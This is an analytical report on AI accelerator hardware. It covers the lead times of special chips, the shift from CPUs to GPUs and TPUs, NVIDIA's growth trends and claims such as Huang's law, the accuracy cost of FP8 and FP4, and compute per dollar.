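Suppose a special chip is k times as fast as an ordinary processor, whose speed doubles every T years. After t years, new ordinary processors are 2^(t/T) times as fast as the old one. They catch up when 2^(t/T) = k, so the lead lasts

t = T·log₂(k)

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) gives the growth rates in the first column below. The other columns are calculated from those rates.

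| Improvement in ordinary processors | T | Lead if k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 25 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, 1985–2005: 52% a year | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 5.5 years | 7.7 years | 11 years |
| Speed, after 2005: 22% a year | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 12 years | 16 years | 23 years |
| Speed per dollar, 2000–2004: 48% a year | 1.8 years | 1.8 years | 5.9 years | 8.2 years | 12 years |
| Speed per dollar, 2008–2013: 8% a year | 9.0 years | 9.0 years | 30 years | 42 years | 60 years |

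The T0's 25-fold lead in 1995 should have lasted until about 2003, close to when the group stopped using it. Most designers had less time than the table suggests, because a chip takes two to three years to develop. A design ten times as fast as the processors available when work began would have kept its lead for only about three years after it went on sale. After 2005, such a design would have kept its lead for about nine years.

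A long lead is worth little if the chip costs too much. Thompson and Spanuth therefore also calculated how many special chips a company must sell before buyers are better off with them. They assumed that development costs $30 million, that making each chip costs $50, and that people replace ordinary processors every four years. Since a special chip costs more, its buyer must keep it for L years to spend no more than on a series of ordinary processors. If N is the number of chips sold,

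L = 2 × (1 + $30 million / ($50 × N))

The special chip is the better choice if its speed-up k is greater than the average speed of the ordinary processors over those years, relative to the first one. With b as the growth rate, that means

k > (exp(bL) − 1) / (bL)

| Speed-up from special chip | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 167,000 | 27,000 |
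| 2 | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The last column is too optimistic. If a company sells only 15,000 chips, each one is so expensive that L comes to 82 years, and nobody keeps a chip that long. The 8% rate is also doubtful because it comes from the US government's price index for processors, which the economists Byrne, Oliner and Sichel have criticised for missing improvements in new models. They estimated that quality-adjusted prices fell more than 40% a year from 2009 to 2013.

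The slowdown in CPUs also affected neural networks less than most programs, because neural networks could use the additional cores. The slowdown made special chips more attractive, but it probably doesn't fully explain why AI researchers switched to GPUs around 2010. Millions of gamers also bought GPUs, so the development cost per chip was small, and researchers could buy one in a shop for a few hundred dollars.

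### Why graphics chips suit neural networks

To draw a three-dimensional scene, a GPU multiplies the coordinates of many thousands of points by small matrices, then runs the same short program on each of millions of pixels to find its colour. One pixel rarely depends on another, so the chip can work on thousands at once. A neural network layer has the same structure. Each output is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, and the chip can compute all the outputs at the same time.

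A CPU has to run many kinds of programs quickly, including ones where each step depends on the one before, so designers give much of the chip to cache and circuits that predict which instruction comes next. GPU designers use more of the chip for arithmetic. When one group of calculations is waiting for data, the GPU switches to another group that is ready.

Thompson and Spanuth compare an Intel Xeon server processor, which they say does 28 calculations in parallel, with an NVIDIA P100, which does 3,584 at less than half the clock speed. This exaggerates the difference, because 28 is the number of program threads the Xeon can run. Each of its 14 cores can do 16 multiply-and-add operations per cycle on 32-bit numbers, so the whole chip can do 224. Using that figure, the P100 has about seven times the Xeon's peak arithmetic speed. It also has 9.5 times the memory bandwidth, although data from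 its nearest cache takes at least six times as many clock cycles to arrive.

### From graphics tricks to AlexNet

Early users of GPUs for AI had to write their calculations as graphics operations, storing matrices as images and multiplying them with a program for colouring pixels. In 2004 Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung used an ATI graphics card this way to make a text-detection network run 20 times as fast. Two Microsoft groups found smaller gains. Steinkraus, Simard and Buck reported a threefold speed-up in 2005 for a simple two-layer network, and Chellapilla, Puri and Simard reported a three- to fourfold speed-up in 2006 for a network that read documents.

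In 2006 NVIDIA replaced the GPU's separate units for points and pixels with a single kind of core that could do a wider range of operations, as Del Sozzo and colleagues describe. The next year it released CUDA, which let programmers write for these cores in a version of the widely used programming language C. Thompson and Spanuth consider difficult programming a major reason why so few people had used GPUs for anything but graphics, even though nearly every computer had one. They give the Cell processor, developed by IBM, Sony and Toshiba, as an example of this problem. It powered the PlayStation 3 from 2006, but its makers ended the line three years later, partly because it was so hard to program.

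In 2009 Raina, Madhavan and Ng at Stanford trained deep belief networks, an early type of deep neural network, up to 70 times as fast on a GPU as on a dual-core CPU. A network with 100 million parameters took about a day to train instead of several weeks. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland used a GPU to speed up training about 40-fold. They used a training method from the 1980s, and their network got 0.35% of handwritten digits wrong on a standard test, a record at the time. The improvement came from training a bigger network on many more images, which would have taken too long on a CPU.

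These speed-ups depend on how well the CPU code was written. Also in 2010, Intel researchers compared an NVIDIA GTX 280 with one of Intel's quad-core processors on 14 types of calculation. After they optimised the code for both, the GPU was only 2.5 times as fast on average. Intel had an interest in that result, but the test suggests that part of the 40- and 70-fold gains came from slow CPU code.

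AlexNet, a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, made GPUs the standard choice for training neural networks. They entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to name what was in a photograph. Its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the best entry in 2011. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and took five to six days to train on 1.2 million images, using two GTX 580 gaming GPUs.

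The network the team wanted was too large for one card, which had 3 GB of memory. During training, that memory has to hold the weights, the corrections to them, and the output of every layer for every image in the batch. The team put half of each layer on each card and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers, to limit the time spent on communication. In the first layer, most of the filters on one card came to ignore colour, while most of those on the other responded to it. Later versions of AlexNet, trained on cards with more memory, were not split.

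In the same year, Google trained a network with about a billion parameters on 16,000 CPU cores, and the network learned to recognise cats in images from YouTube. In 2013, Adam Coates and colleagues trained a network of the same size on three servers with four GPUs each. Hooker says they used only four GPUs, which appears to be the number in one server.

### Google's first TPU

Google began discussing specialised chips in 2006. It decided against them because the few programs that would have benefited could already run almost for free on spare capacity in its data centres. In 2013 it calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to handle the speech recognition. It then designed and installed the first TPU in 15 months. This chip only ran trained networks, and Google kept buying GPUs to train them.

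The TPU's main component is a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers for 8-bit integers. Each multiplier holds one weight. On every clock cycle, it multiplies the weight by an input from the multiplier on its left and adds the product to a running total from the multiplier above. It then passes the input to the right and the new total down. Finished totals come out at the bottom. The chip reads each input from on-chip memory once and uses it 256 times, which saves energy because reading a large memory takes much more energy than multiplying. The 65,536 multipliers each perform two operations per cycle at 700 MHz, so the chip's peak speed is 92 trillion operations per second.

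Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU that Google used at the same time. They tested the chips on six networks that represented 95% of the neural-network work in Google's data centres.

| | Intel Haswell CPU | NVIDIA K80 (one of its two chips) | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second | 1.3 trillion (floating-point) | 2.8 trillion (floating-point) | 92 trillion (8-bit integer) |
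| Memory bandwidth | 51 GB/s | 160 GB/s | 34 GB/s |
| Power when busy | 145 W | 98 W | 40 W |
| Average speed, weighted by use | 1 | 1.9 | 29 |
| Lowest and highest speed on one network | 1 | 0.3 to 2.7 | 1.2 to 71 |

The speeds in the last two rows are relative to the CPU. The GPU did poorly partly because it had to answer users quickly. For one network, 99% of replies had to arrive within 7 milliseconds. The GPU could only meet this limit by processing about 16 requests at a time, which cut its output to 37% of its maximum. The TPU could process 200 at a time within the same limit and reach 80% of its maximum.

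Memory bandwidth limited the TPU's speed, as it does for later chips. Filling the grid with new weights means moving 64 kilobytes, which takes about 1,350 clock cycles at 34 GB/s. If the chip uses those weights for only 200 requests, one per cycle, the grid is busy at most 15% of the time. A network that used each set of weights for 200 requests had a measured speed of 13% of the peak. The paper estimates that the K80's faster type of memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's average speed.

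The comparison favours the TPU in some ways. Almost everyone who wrote the paper had worked on the chip. They also ran the CPU with floating-point numbers rather than the simpler 8-bit integers. On the one network they converted, 8-bit integers made the CPU about 3.5 times as fast. If the other networks had gained as much, the TPU's average lead over the CPU would have fallen from 29-fold to about 8-fold. Google also switched off a mode that raises the K80's clock speed, because the servers would have needed more power and cooling. In a test on one network, the mode made the GPU 1.4 times as fast but raised its power use 1.3-fold.

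By 2015 the TPU's main rivals were GPUs, which were improving much faster than CPUs. If GPU speed doubles every 1.4 years, a 15-fold lead over GPUs lasts about five and a half years. NVIDIA's P40, released in 2016, could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the TPU's peak, though it drew 250 watts. A company that designs its own AI chip therefore has to keep releasing new generations.

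Microsoft chose field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure after buying them. Its first version ran image networks 2.3 times as fast as a two-CPU, 16-core server. Google had also started with FPGAs but gave them up because the GPUs of the time were faster.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. She calls this the hardware lottery. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks ran slowly on CPUs, and the field took them seriously only after GPUs made large ones practical.

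Cireşan's result supports this, since he used an old method on new hardware. If CPUs improve by 22% a year, they take about 19 years to become 40 times as fast. But a lack of data also held neural networks back. AlexNet needed 1.2 million labelled photographs, and the ImageNet collection appeared only in 2009. Google trained a large network on 16,000 CPU cores, so a rich company could manage without GPUs. Some researchers also had hardware made for neural networks around 1990. The Berkeley group built the Ring Array Processor to train neural networks, although Hooker lists it among machines designed for logic programming.

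Hooker gives capsule networks as an example of an idea that may have lost out because of the available hardware. They were meant to recognise objects from different angles better than ordinary image networks do. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because some of their steps don't fit the matrix multiplication that these chips do best. This makes them expensive to study, but it doesn't prove that they would have succeeded on other hardware, and Hooker acknowledges that such claims are hard to test.

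*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful, arguing that researchers can influence hardware too, by writing algorithms and software for new designs before they are widely available and so creating a market for them. Some evidence supports this. NVIDIA added 16-bit arithmetic to its GPU cores in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, after important customers had come to use its GPUs mainly for neural networks. In 2020 it added support for networks in which many weights are zero. Researchers had already found that they could remove scattered weights with little loss of accuracy, but the chips only skip zeros in a fixed pattern, so researchers also had to adapt their method to the hardware.

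All of these features served ideas that had already worked on existing chips. According to Hooker, a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million to develop and pays off only if people use it for more than three years. Investors are unlikely to take that risk for an idea that nobody can test cheaply, so useful ideas tend to get their own hardware only if they first run tolerably well on chips built for other purposes.

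The formula for a special chip's lead can also be used to estimate roughly how long an idea is delayed if it runs poorly on GPUs. Suppose an idea runs a tenth as efficiently on GPUs as a rival idea. If GPU speed doubles every 1.4 years, the idea needs nearly five years to reach the scale its rival has today, and the rival keeps growing in the meantime.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that concentrating on ideas that suit current chips also speeds up progress. But it warns that chips optimised for transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which writes a rough version of a whole passage and then refines it. Text diffusion is a fairly weak example, since most text diffusion models are built from transformers and run well on GPUs. Ideas that don't rely on large matrix multiplications face a much bigger disadvantage.

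### Today's main chip families

Five companies design most of the world's AI chips:

| Designer | Main AI chips | Type | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Hopper and Blackwell | GPU | TSMC |
| Google | TPU | Purpose-built | TSMC |
| Amazon | Trainium | Purpose-built | TSMC |
| AMD | Instinct | GPU | TSMC |
| Huawei | Ascend | Purpose-built | Mainly SMIC, in China |

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all advanced AI chips. Huawei uses a separate supply chain because American export controls restrict its access to TSMC. GPUs and purpose-built chips have become more alike, because NVIDIA's GPUs now contain tensor cores, which, like the TPU's grid, only multiply matrices.

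According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five companies had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. NVIDIA accounted for about half of the chips and more than 66% of the computing capacity. Google shipped the second-largest number, mostly for its own data centres, and Huawei had about 6% of the chips in 2025. For leading chips since NVIDIA's V100 in 2017, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

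## How fast have AI accelerators improved?

The peak 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's fastest data-centre GPU has doubled about every 1.3 years since 2007. Over the same period, the 32-bit speed of the ordinary cores on those GPUs has doubled only about every 2.2 years. The difference comes from tensor cores and shorter number formats, which gave large gains that engineers can't keep repeating. Published growth rates for AI chips differ mainly because only some of them include these gains.

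### Eighteen years of NVIDIA GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues' dataset covers 102 GPUs, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They took the data from NVIDIA's documents where they could and otherwise from online hardware databases. The dataset includes only GPUs that work alongside a separate CPU, so it leaves out NVIDIA's "superchips", which combine the two. It counts a GPU made of two pieces of silicon as one GPU.

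NVIDIA's GPUs had no 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so the study substitutes 32-bit speed for earlier models. When a GPU's tensor cores support a format, the study uses their speed rather than that of the ordinary cores. It then fits exponential curves to all 102 GPUs and, separately, to 18 GPUs that were the fastest of their year. The study selects these 18 from models with a known launch price, comparing the average of each GPU's peak speeds at 16, 32 and 64 bits.

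| | All GPUs: growth per year | Doubling time | Fastest each year: growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (FP16) | 62.3% | 1.43 years | 68.7% | 1.32 years |
| 32-bit speed (FP32) | 51.4% | 1.67 years | 57.8% | 1.5 years |
| 64-bit speed (FP64), models with many FP64 cores | 40.1% | 2.05 years | 41.2% | 2.0 years |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 5.0 years | 22.7% | 3.4 years |
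| Rated power | 4.6% | 15 years | 8.6% | 8.5 years |

The 16-bit speed of the fastest GPUs has grown only slightly more slowly than the speed of Intel's desktop processors did in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling still worked. But Intel's chips got faster then without a comparable rise in price and power use. The price of NVIDIA's best GPU has risen 22.7% a year, so speed per dollar has grown more slowly than speed.

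All these speeds are for dense data. For programs that can use NVIDIA's sparse mode, which skips half the numbers, 16-bit speed across all GPUs has doubled every 1.27 years instead of every 1.43.

### Why Epoch AI found slower growth

In 2023 Epoch AI found that the speed of accelerators commonly used by researchers since 2010 had doubled every 2.3 years (90% interval 2.1 to 2.6). That figure covers only 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary cores. Epoch AI separately reported that, compared with the same chip's 32-bit speed, tensor cores were on average about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers and 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. On the H100, they were about 15 and 30 times as fast. At the 2.3-year doubling rate, ordinary cores would take seven years to become 8 times as fast.

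Comparing two GPUs reproduces both results. The C870, from 2007, could do 0.35 trillion 32-bit operations per second. The ordinary cores of the B200, from 2024, can do 80 trillion, which is 229 times as many and means a doubling every 2.2 years. Its tensor cores can do 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is 6,400 times as many as the C870 and means a doubling every 1.3 years. The two studies' results therefore differ mostly because they measured different things.

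Estimates of growth also depend on which chips are included. Epoch AI included chips other than NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, and its current database covers more than 180 accelerators. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that such a list gives too much weight to chips that few people use. They compare their results with a later analysis by Epoch AI, which found growth of 36% a year at 16 bits and 28% at 32 bits. That analysis fits separate lines to ordinary cores and tensor cores, so neither line includes the jump from one to the other.

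Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two kinds of core because adding more of one leaves less room on the chip for the other. If NVIDIA removes some ordinary cores to make room for tensor cores, a study of ordinary cores alone would show a decline in performance, even though the chip trains neural networks faster. The combined figure is more useful to someone who trains neural networks, while Epoch AI's figure is a better guide to how fast the same kind of arithmetic improves.

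The economists Baily, Byrne and colleagues found even slower growth, at 23% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the economists used 32-bit speeds without tensor cores and included laptop and desktop GPUs.

### Why tensor cores and short formats are fast

Before a processor can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and collect the numbers. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by NVIDIA's chief scientist, puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction on an older manufacturing process. A 16-bit multiplication and addition uses only 1.5 picojoules, so 95% of the energy goes to overhead.

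A tensor core does many multiplications with each instruction. The first version, in the V100, multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices and added a third, which takes 64 multiply-and-add operations. Dally gives 110 picojoules for the arithmetic in a tensor instruction. If the instruction does 64 operations, it uses 140 picojoules including overhead, or about 2.2 per operation. An ordinary core uses 31.5 per operation, about 14 times as much. The chip can use the saved energy to do more arithmetic.

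Shorter number formats save space as well as energy. As in long multiplication on paper, a multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its area grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. An FP32 number has 24 significant binary digits and an FP16 number has 11, so an FP32 multiplier should be about 4.8 times as large. Dally's measured areas, 7,700 and 1,640 square micrometres, differ by a factor of 4.7. His energy figures differ by a factor of 3.4.

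Halving the number of bits lets a designer fit more than twice as many multipliers into the same space. NVIDIA has usually only doubled the speed with each halving, perhaps because the wires and on-chip memory can supply only twice as many numbers.

### Six flagship chips

The next table splits the peak speed of six NVIDIA flagships into the number of processing blocks, the work each block does per clock cycle and the clock frequency. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reported that NVIDIA announced the latest, Rubin, in January 2026. The figures for chips up to the H100 come from NVIDIA's data sheets and white papers. The clock frequencies of the B200 and Rubin are calculated from their peak speeds.

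| GPU | Year | Blocks | 16-bit operations per block per cycle | Clock | Peak 16-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 56 | 256 | 1.48 GHz | 21 |
| V100 | 2017 | 80 | 1,024 | 1.53 GHz | 125 |
| A100 | 2020 | 108 | 2,048 | 1.41 GHz | 312 |
| H100 | 2022 | 132 | 4,096 | 1.83 GHz | 990 |
| B200 | 2024 | 148 | 8,192 | about 1.9 GHz | 2,250 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 224 | 8,192 | about 2.2 GHz | 4,000 |

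Peak speed rose about 189-fold in ten years because the number of blocks quadrupled, each block did 32 times as much work per clock cycle, and clock speed rose by half. NVIDIA says Rubin's tensor cores do twice as much per clock cycle as Blackwell's. If that were true at 16 bits, the clock would run at only 1.1 GHz, so the doubling seems to apply only to shorter number formats.

More work per block also takes more transistors. The following table shows the transistors, area and power NVIDIA used to reach these speeds. The areas of the B200 and Rubin are approximate, and so is Rubin's power, which comes from *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* by Tom's Hardware.

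| GPU | Transistors | Silicon area | Rated power | 16-bit operations per cycle per million transistors | Trillion 16-bit FLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 15.3 billion | 610 mm² | 300 W | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| V100 | 21.1 billion | 815 mm² | 300 W | 3.9 | 0.42 |
| A100 | 54.2 billion | 826 mm² | 400 W | 4.1 | 0.78 |
| H100 | 80 billion | 814 mm² | 700 W | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| B200 | 208 billion | 1,600 mm² | 1,000 W | 5.8 | 2.3 |
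| Rubin | 336 billion | 1,600 mm² | 1,800 W | 5.5 | 2.2 |

From the P100 to Rubin, silicon area increased 2.6-fold, transistors per square millimetre 8.4-fold, clock speed 1.5-fold, and 16-bit operations per transistor per cycle 5.8-fold. Multiplying these factors gives the 189-fold gain in 16-bit operations per second, apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, smaller transistors account for about 40% of the growth and better use of each transistor for about a third.

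Most of the improvement in 16-bit arithmetic per transistor came in 2017. The V100 had 38% more transistors than the P100 but did almost six times as much 16-bit arithmetic, because it had tensor cores. Larger tensor cores increased arithmetic per transistor again in the H100. Since then, 16-bit arithmetic per transistor has fallen, probably because NVIDIA uses more of the chip for shorter number formats and for moving data.

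### Gains that recur and gains that come once

Transistors are still shrinking, but slowly. TSMC made the P100 on a 16-nanometre process. It makes Rubin on its 3-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 3.3 years between the two chips.

Silicon area can also keep growing, though this adds to the cost. A lithography machine can print a chip of at most about 860 square millimetres, and NVIDIA came close to that limit with the V100. For the next seven years its flagships stayed about the same size. The B200 then joined two chips of nearly the maximum size with a link fast enough for software to treat them as one GPU. NVIDIA could add more chips to future GPUs, but each extra chip would need more silicon, power and cooling. A GPU made of four chips would be twice as fast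 as one made of two, but the cost per operation would not fall.

Large chips are also more likely to contain defects. NVIDIA therefore includes spare cores in its designs and switches off the faulty ones. The full H100 design has 18,432 ordinary cores, but the versions on sale have at most 16,896.

Switching from ordinary cores to tensor cores provides a one-time gain in speed. AMD added its equivalent, matrix units, in 2020, three years after NVIDIA introduced tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that NVIDIA's best GPU had 5.1 times the 16-bit speed of AMD's in 2017. By 2025, AMD was 12% ahead. NVIDIA's 16-bit speed grew 18-fold over those eight years, doubling every 1.9 years, so AMD's must have grown about 100-fold, doubling every 1.2 years. AMD's growth includes the gain from adding matrix units, while NVIDIA already had tensor cores at the start of the period.

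By the same comparison, two one-time gains account for roughly 24% of the long-run growth in 16-bit speed, measured on a logarithmic scale. Between the C870 in 2007 and the B200 in 2024, speed grew 6,400-fold. The introduction of 16-bit arithmetic contributed a factor of 2, and the V100's tensor cores contributed a factor of about 4.1 beyond what its extra transistors and higher clock explain. Without these two gains, speed would have grown about 780-fold and doubled every 1.8 years instead of every 1.3.

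This is probably an underestimate, because later GPUs used most of their extra transistors for larger tensor cores. If the B200's ordinary cores are the baseline, tensor cores and 16-bit numbers account for 38% of the growth. Some of the remaining growth is not recurring progress either, because it came from adding a second chip and raising power from 171 to 1,000 watts.

Growth since 2017 supports the lower rate. Peak 16-bit speed doubled every 1.8 years from the V100 to Rubin, and every two years from the H100 to Rubin. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the rates they measured will last, because many of the gains came from changes that may soon yield less.

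### Huang's law

A much faster rate is often called Huang's law, after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Merritt writes in *Heeding Huang’s Law*, an article on NVIDIA's blog, that the magazine IEEE Spectrum was the first to use the name. The definition has changed. The Chip Letter's *There’s a new law going on* quotes a 2020 Wall Street Journal column in which Christopher Mims wrote that the performance of AI chips more than doubles every two years. His data came from Dally, whose own chart shows a 317-fold rise in eight years, or a doubling every year.

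By 2023 Dally's chart showed a 1,000-fold rise in ten years. It starts with the K20X, which did 3.94 trillion 32-bit operations per second, and ends with the H100, which does 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second on sparse data. Dally splits the gain into four factors. The last column is calculated from these factors and gives each one's share of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of gain | Factor | Share of growth |
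|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 40% |
| Instructions that do more work, including tensor instructions | 12.5 | 37% |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros in sparse data | 2 | 10% |

Dally attributes a much smaller share of the improvement to smaller transistors than the 40% in the comparison of the P100 and Rubin, partly because his chart includes the change from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers. He also seems to attribute all the speedup from tensor cores to instructions, although large tensor cores need many transistors. His list omits power, which rose from 235 watts for the K20X to 700 watts for the H100.

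In 2024, Huang presented another version, which compared the P100's 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second with the B200's 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations on sparse data, a 1,000-fold gain in eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this is growth of 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years, but object that the comparison covers only five GPUs and mixes number formats. Buyers in 2024 could use 4-bit numbers, so the comparison is no worse than questionable as a record of past progress. It doesn't work as a forecast, because number formats can't keep getting shorter.

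If both chips use 16-bit numbers and dense data, the B200 is only 118 times as fast as the P100. The remaining factor of almost nine comes mostly from using 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones and from counting sparse operations. Even a 1-bit format that somehow kept enough accuracy would probably be only about four times as fast as a 4-bit one.

The MIT study mixes formats too, though far less. Its 16-bit trend starts with 32-bit speeds, which the team defends by saying that older GPUs had no faster way to do 16-bit arithmetic. Its 32-bit trend counts tensor-core operations in TF32, a format that Epoch AI describes as having 19 bits. Including TF32 is an important reason that 32-bit speed appears to double every 1.67 years.

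### What FP8 and FP4 cost in accuracy

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a fraction that sets its precision. FP16 has 5 bits for the exponent and 10 for the fraction. The main FP8 format has 4 and 3, and FP4 has 2 and 1. An FP4 number can therefore only be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6.

| Format | Largest rounding error | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
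| FP16 | 0.05% | 990 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| FP8 | 6% | 1,980 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| FP4 | 20% | – | 9,000 | 14,000 | 35,000 |

The rounding errors are for numbers in the normal range of each format (for FP4, from 1 to 6), and the speeds are in trillions of dense operations per second. Del Sozzo and colleagues left out FP8 and FP4 because halving a number's length had usually doubled the speed, so the 16-bit trend would cover them too. That pattern no longer holds for the newest chips. The B300 is no faster than the B200 at 16 or 8 bits but more than 50% faster at 4 bits. According to NVIDIA, Rubin does 4.4 times as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. It is 1.8 times as fast as the B200 at 16 bits and 3.9 times as fast at 8 and 4 bits.

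NVIDIA also advertises 50,000 trillion FP4 operations per second for Rubin, but its specification marks this as a sparse figure. NVIDIA describes one use of sparsity in attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with the others. The chip keeps two of every four intermediate scores and skips the rest. NVIDIA calls the method safe but gives no accuracy measurements with that claim.

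A network can tolerate large rounding errors because each output adds up thousands of products, and many of the errors cancel. A bigger problem is the narrow range of FP4. NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, therefore stores numbers in blocks of 16 that share a scale factor. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.12. With a scale of 0.02, the chip stores it as 6, and it stores a weight of 0.04 as exactly 2. If the block also contained a weight of 1.2, the scale would have to be 0.2, and the weight of 0.04 would become 0.2 and round to zero. Small blocks limit how many weights such an outlier can affect. The shared factor takes up 8 bits, so each number takes up an average of 4.5 bits.

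Training in FP8 has reduced accuracy only slightly. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the training error of its FP8 test models stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers. It kept the most sensitive steps in longer formats. In 2025, NVIDIA reported training a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in FP4, with some layers kept in 16-bit. Its training error was about 1–1.5% higher than that of a version trained in FP8, and it scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the FP8 version.

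These results come from companies with a reason to promote the formats, and they involve careful adjustments to training. Simply converting a model to FP4 after training may lose more accuracy. The conversion also takes extra computation, and the best method often depends on the model and the data, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note. The full speed-up applies only to the parts of a model that tolerate FP4.

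### The decline of FP64

Simulations of weather, fluids and molecules often run for millions of steps, each starting from the result of the one before, so small rounding errors can build up. Scientists have traditionally used FP64, which keeps about 16 decimal digits, while FP32 keeps about seven. Neural networks don't need that much precision, and FP64 units take up a lot of space on a chip.

NVIDIA's best FP64 speed peaked at 67 trillion operations per second with the H100 in 2022. NVIDIA's later B300 has so few FP64 cores that AMD's best GPU of the same year is 63 times as fast at this precision. The MIT study excludes GPUs with few FP64 cores from its trend for the fastest chips, so its growth rate of 41.2% a year leaves out the B300 and overstates recent progress.

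Rubin has more FP64 hardware than the B300 but slightly less than the H100, according to figures from NVIDIA in trillions of operations per second:

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 on ordinary cores | 34 | 40 | 33 |
| FP64 matrix multiplication | 67 | 150 (emulated) | 200 (emulated) |

To emulate FP64, software splits each long number into several short pieces, multiplies the pieces on the tensor cores and adds up the results. With seven pieces per number, one multiplication becomes up to 49 short ones, though the software can skip those that affect only the last digits. Tensor cores are now so fast at short formats that this can still be faster than dedicated FP64 hardware. But the method works only for matrix multiplication, and the number of pieces needed depends on how widely the values vary. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* says that emulation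 isn't a fully equivalent replacement.

NVIDIA argues that its customers lose little. In its analysis of real simulation programs, matrix multiplication often produced the highest FP64 speeds, and memory bandwidth limited many of the other calculations. Rubin's figures are consistent with this. It can do 33 trillion FP64 operations and move 19.2 terabytes of data per second, so a program needs to do only 1.7 operations per byte to keep the FP64 cores busy, compared with about 10 on the H100. A program that does one operation per byte would run almost six times as fast on Rubin as on the H100, even though Rubin's cores are slightly slower. Programs that do a lot of FP64 arithmetic on each number, but not as matrix multiplication, would gain nothing.

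### Speed per watt

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed per watt among the fastest GPUs of each year grew 55.4% a year, doubling every 1.57 years. Epoch AI found that 32-bit speed per watt without tensor cores doubled every 3.0 years. As with raw speed, most of the difference comes from tensor cores and shorter number formats. Epoch AI's figure is close to the roughly two and a half years that Koomey and Naffziger found for general-purpose computers since 2000.

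Both studies divide peak speed, which real jobs rarely reach, by rated power, which is the amount of heat the cooling system has to handle. Rated power differs from the power a GPU draws in a real job. It is often about two-thirds of the GPU's maximum draw, according to Hennessy and Patterson, whom the MIT study cites. GPUs account for about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, so doubling their efficiency would cut the energy for a given job by about 20% if everything else stayed the same.

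In 16-bit arithmetic, efficiency seems to have stopped rising. The B200 does about 2.3 trillion operations per second per watt, and Rubin does about 2.2 trillion if it draws 1,800 watts. That power figure is an early estimate, but even if the real one is about 10% lower, Rubin would be only about 10% more efficient than the B200. At 8 and 4 bits, Rubin is a little more than twice as efficient as the B200.

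Early tests of whole systems show larger gains. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that engineering samples of a Rubin rack, running the language model DeepSeek R1, delivered 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of a GB200 rack. NVIDIA projects up to ten times for a different model. Answering questions depends heavily on software and on memory bandwidth, which is much higher on Rubin. Better software has made the GB200 faster since 2025, so Rubin's lead would have been larger if the GB200 still ran its original software.

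## How much more computation does a dollar buy?

Between 2023 and 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more peak computing speed each year. Studies of GPUs over longer periods mostly found growth of 25% to 45% a year. Total spending on AI chips grew faster, about fivefold from 2023 to 2025, so most of the new computing capacity came from buying more chips. In 2026, GPU rental prices rose, so a dollar rented less time on the same chip.

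### What the average buyer gets

The 49% figure comes from a study that Epoch AI published in August 2026. It covers 24 chips: seven each from NVIDIA and AMD, six from Google, two from Huawei, and one each from Amazon and the Chinese company Cambricon. For each quarter, the study divides the combined speed of all the chips sold by the amount that buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ(speed × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold)

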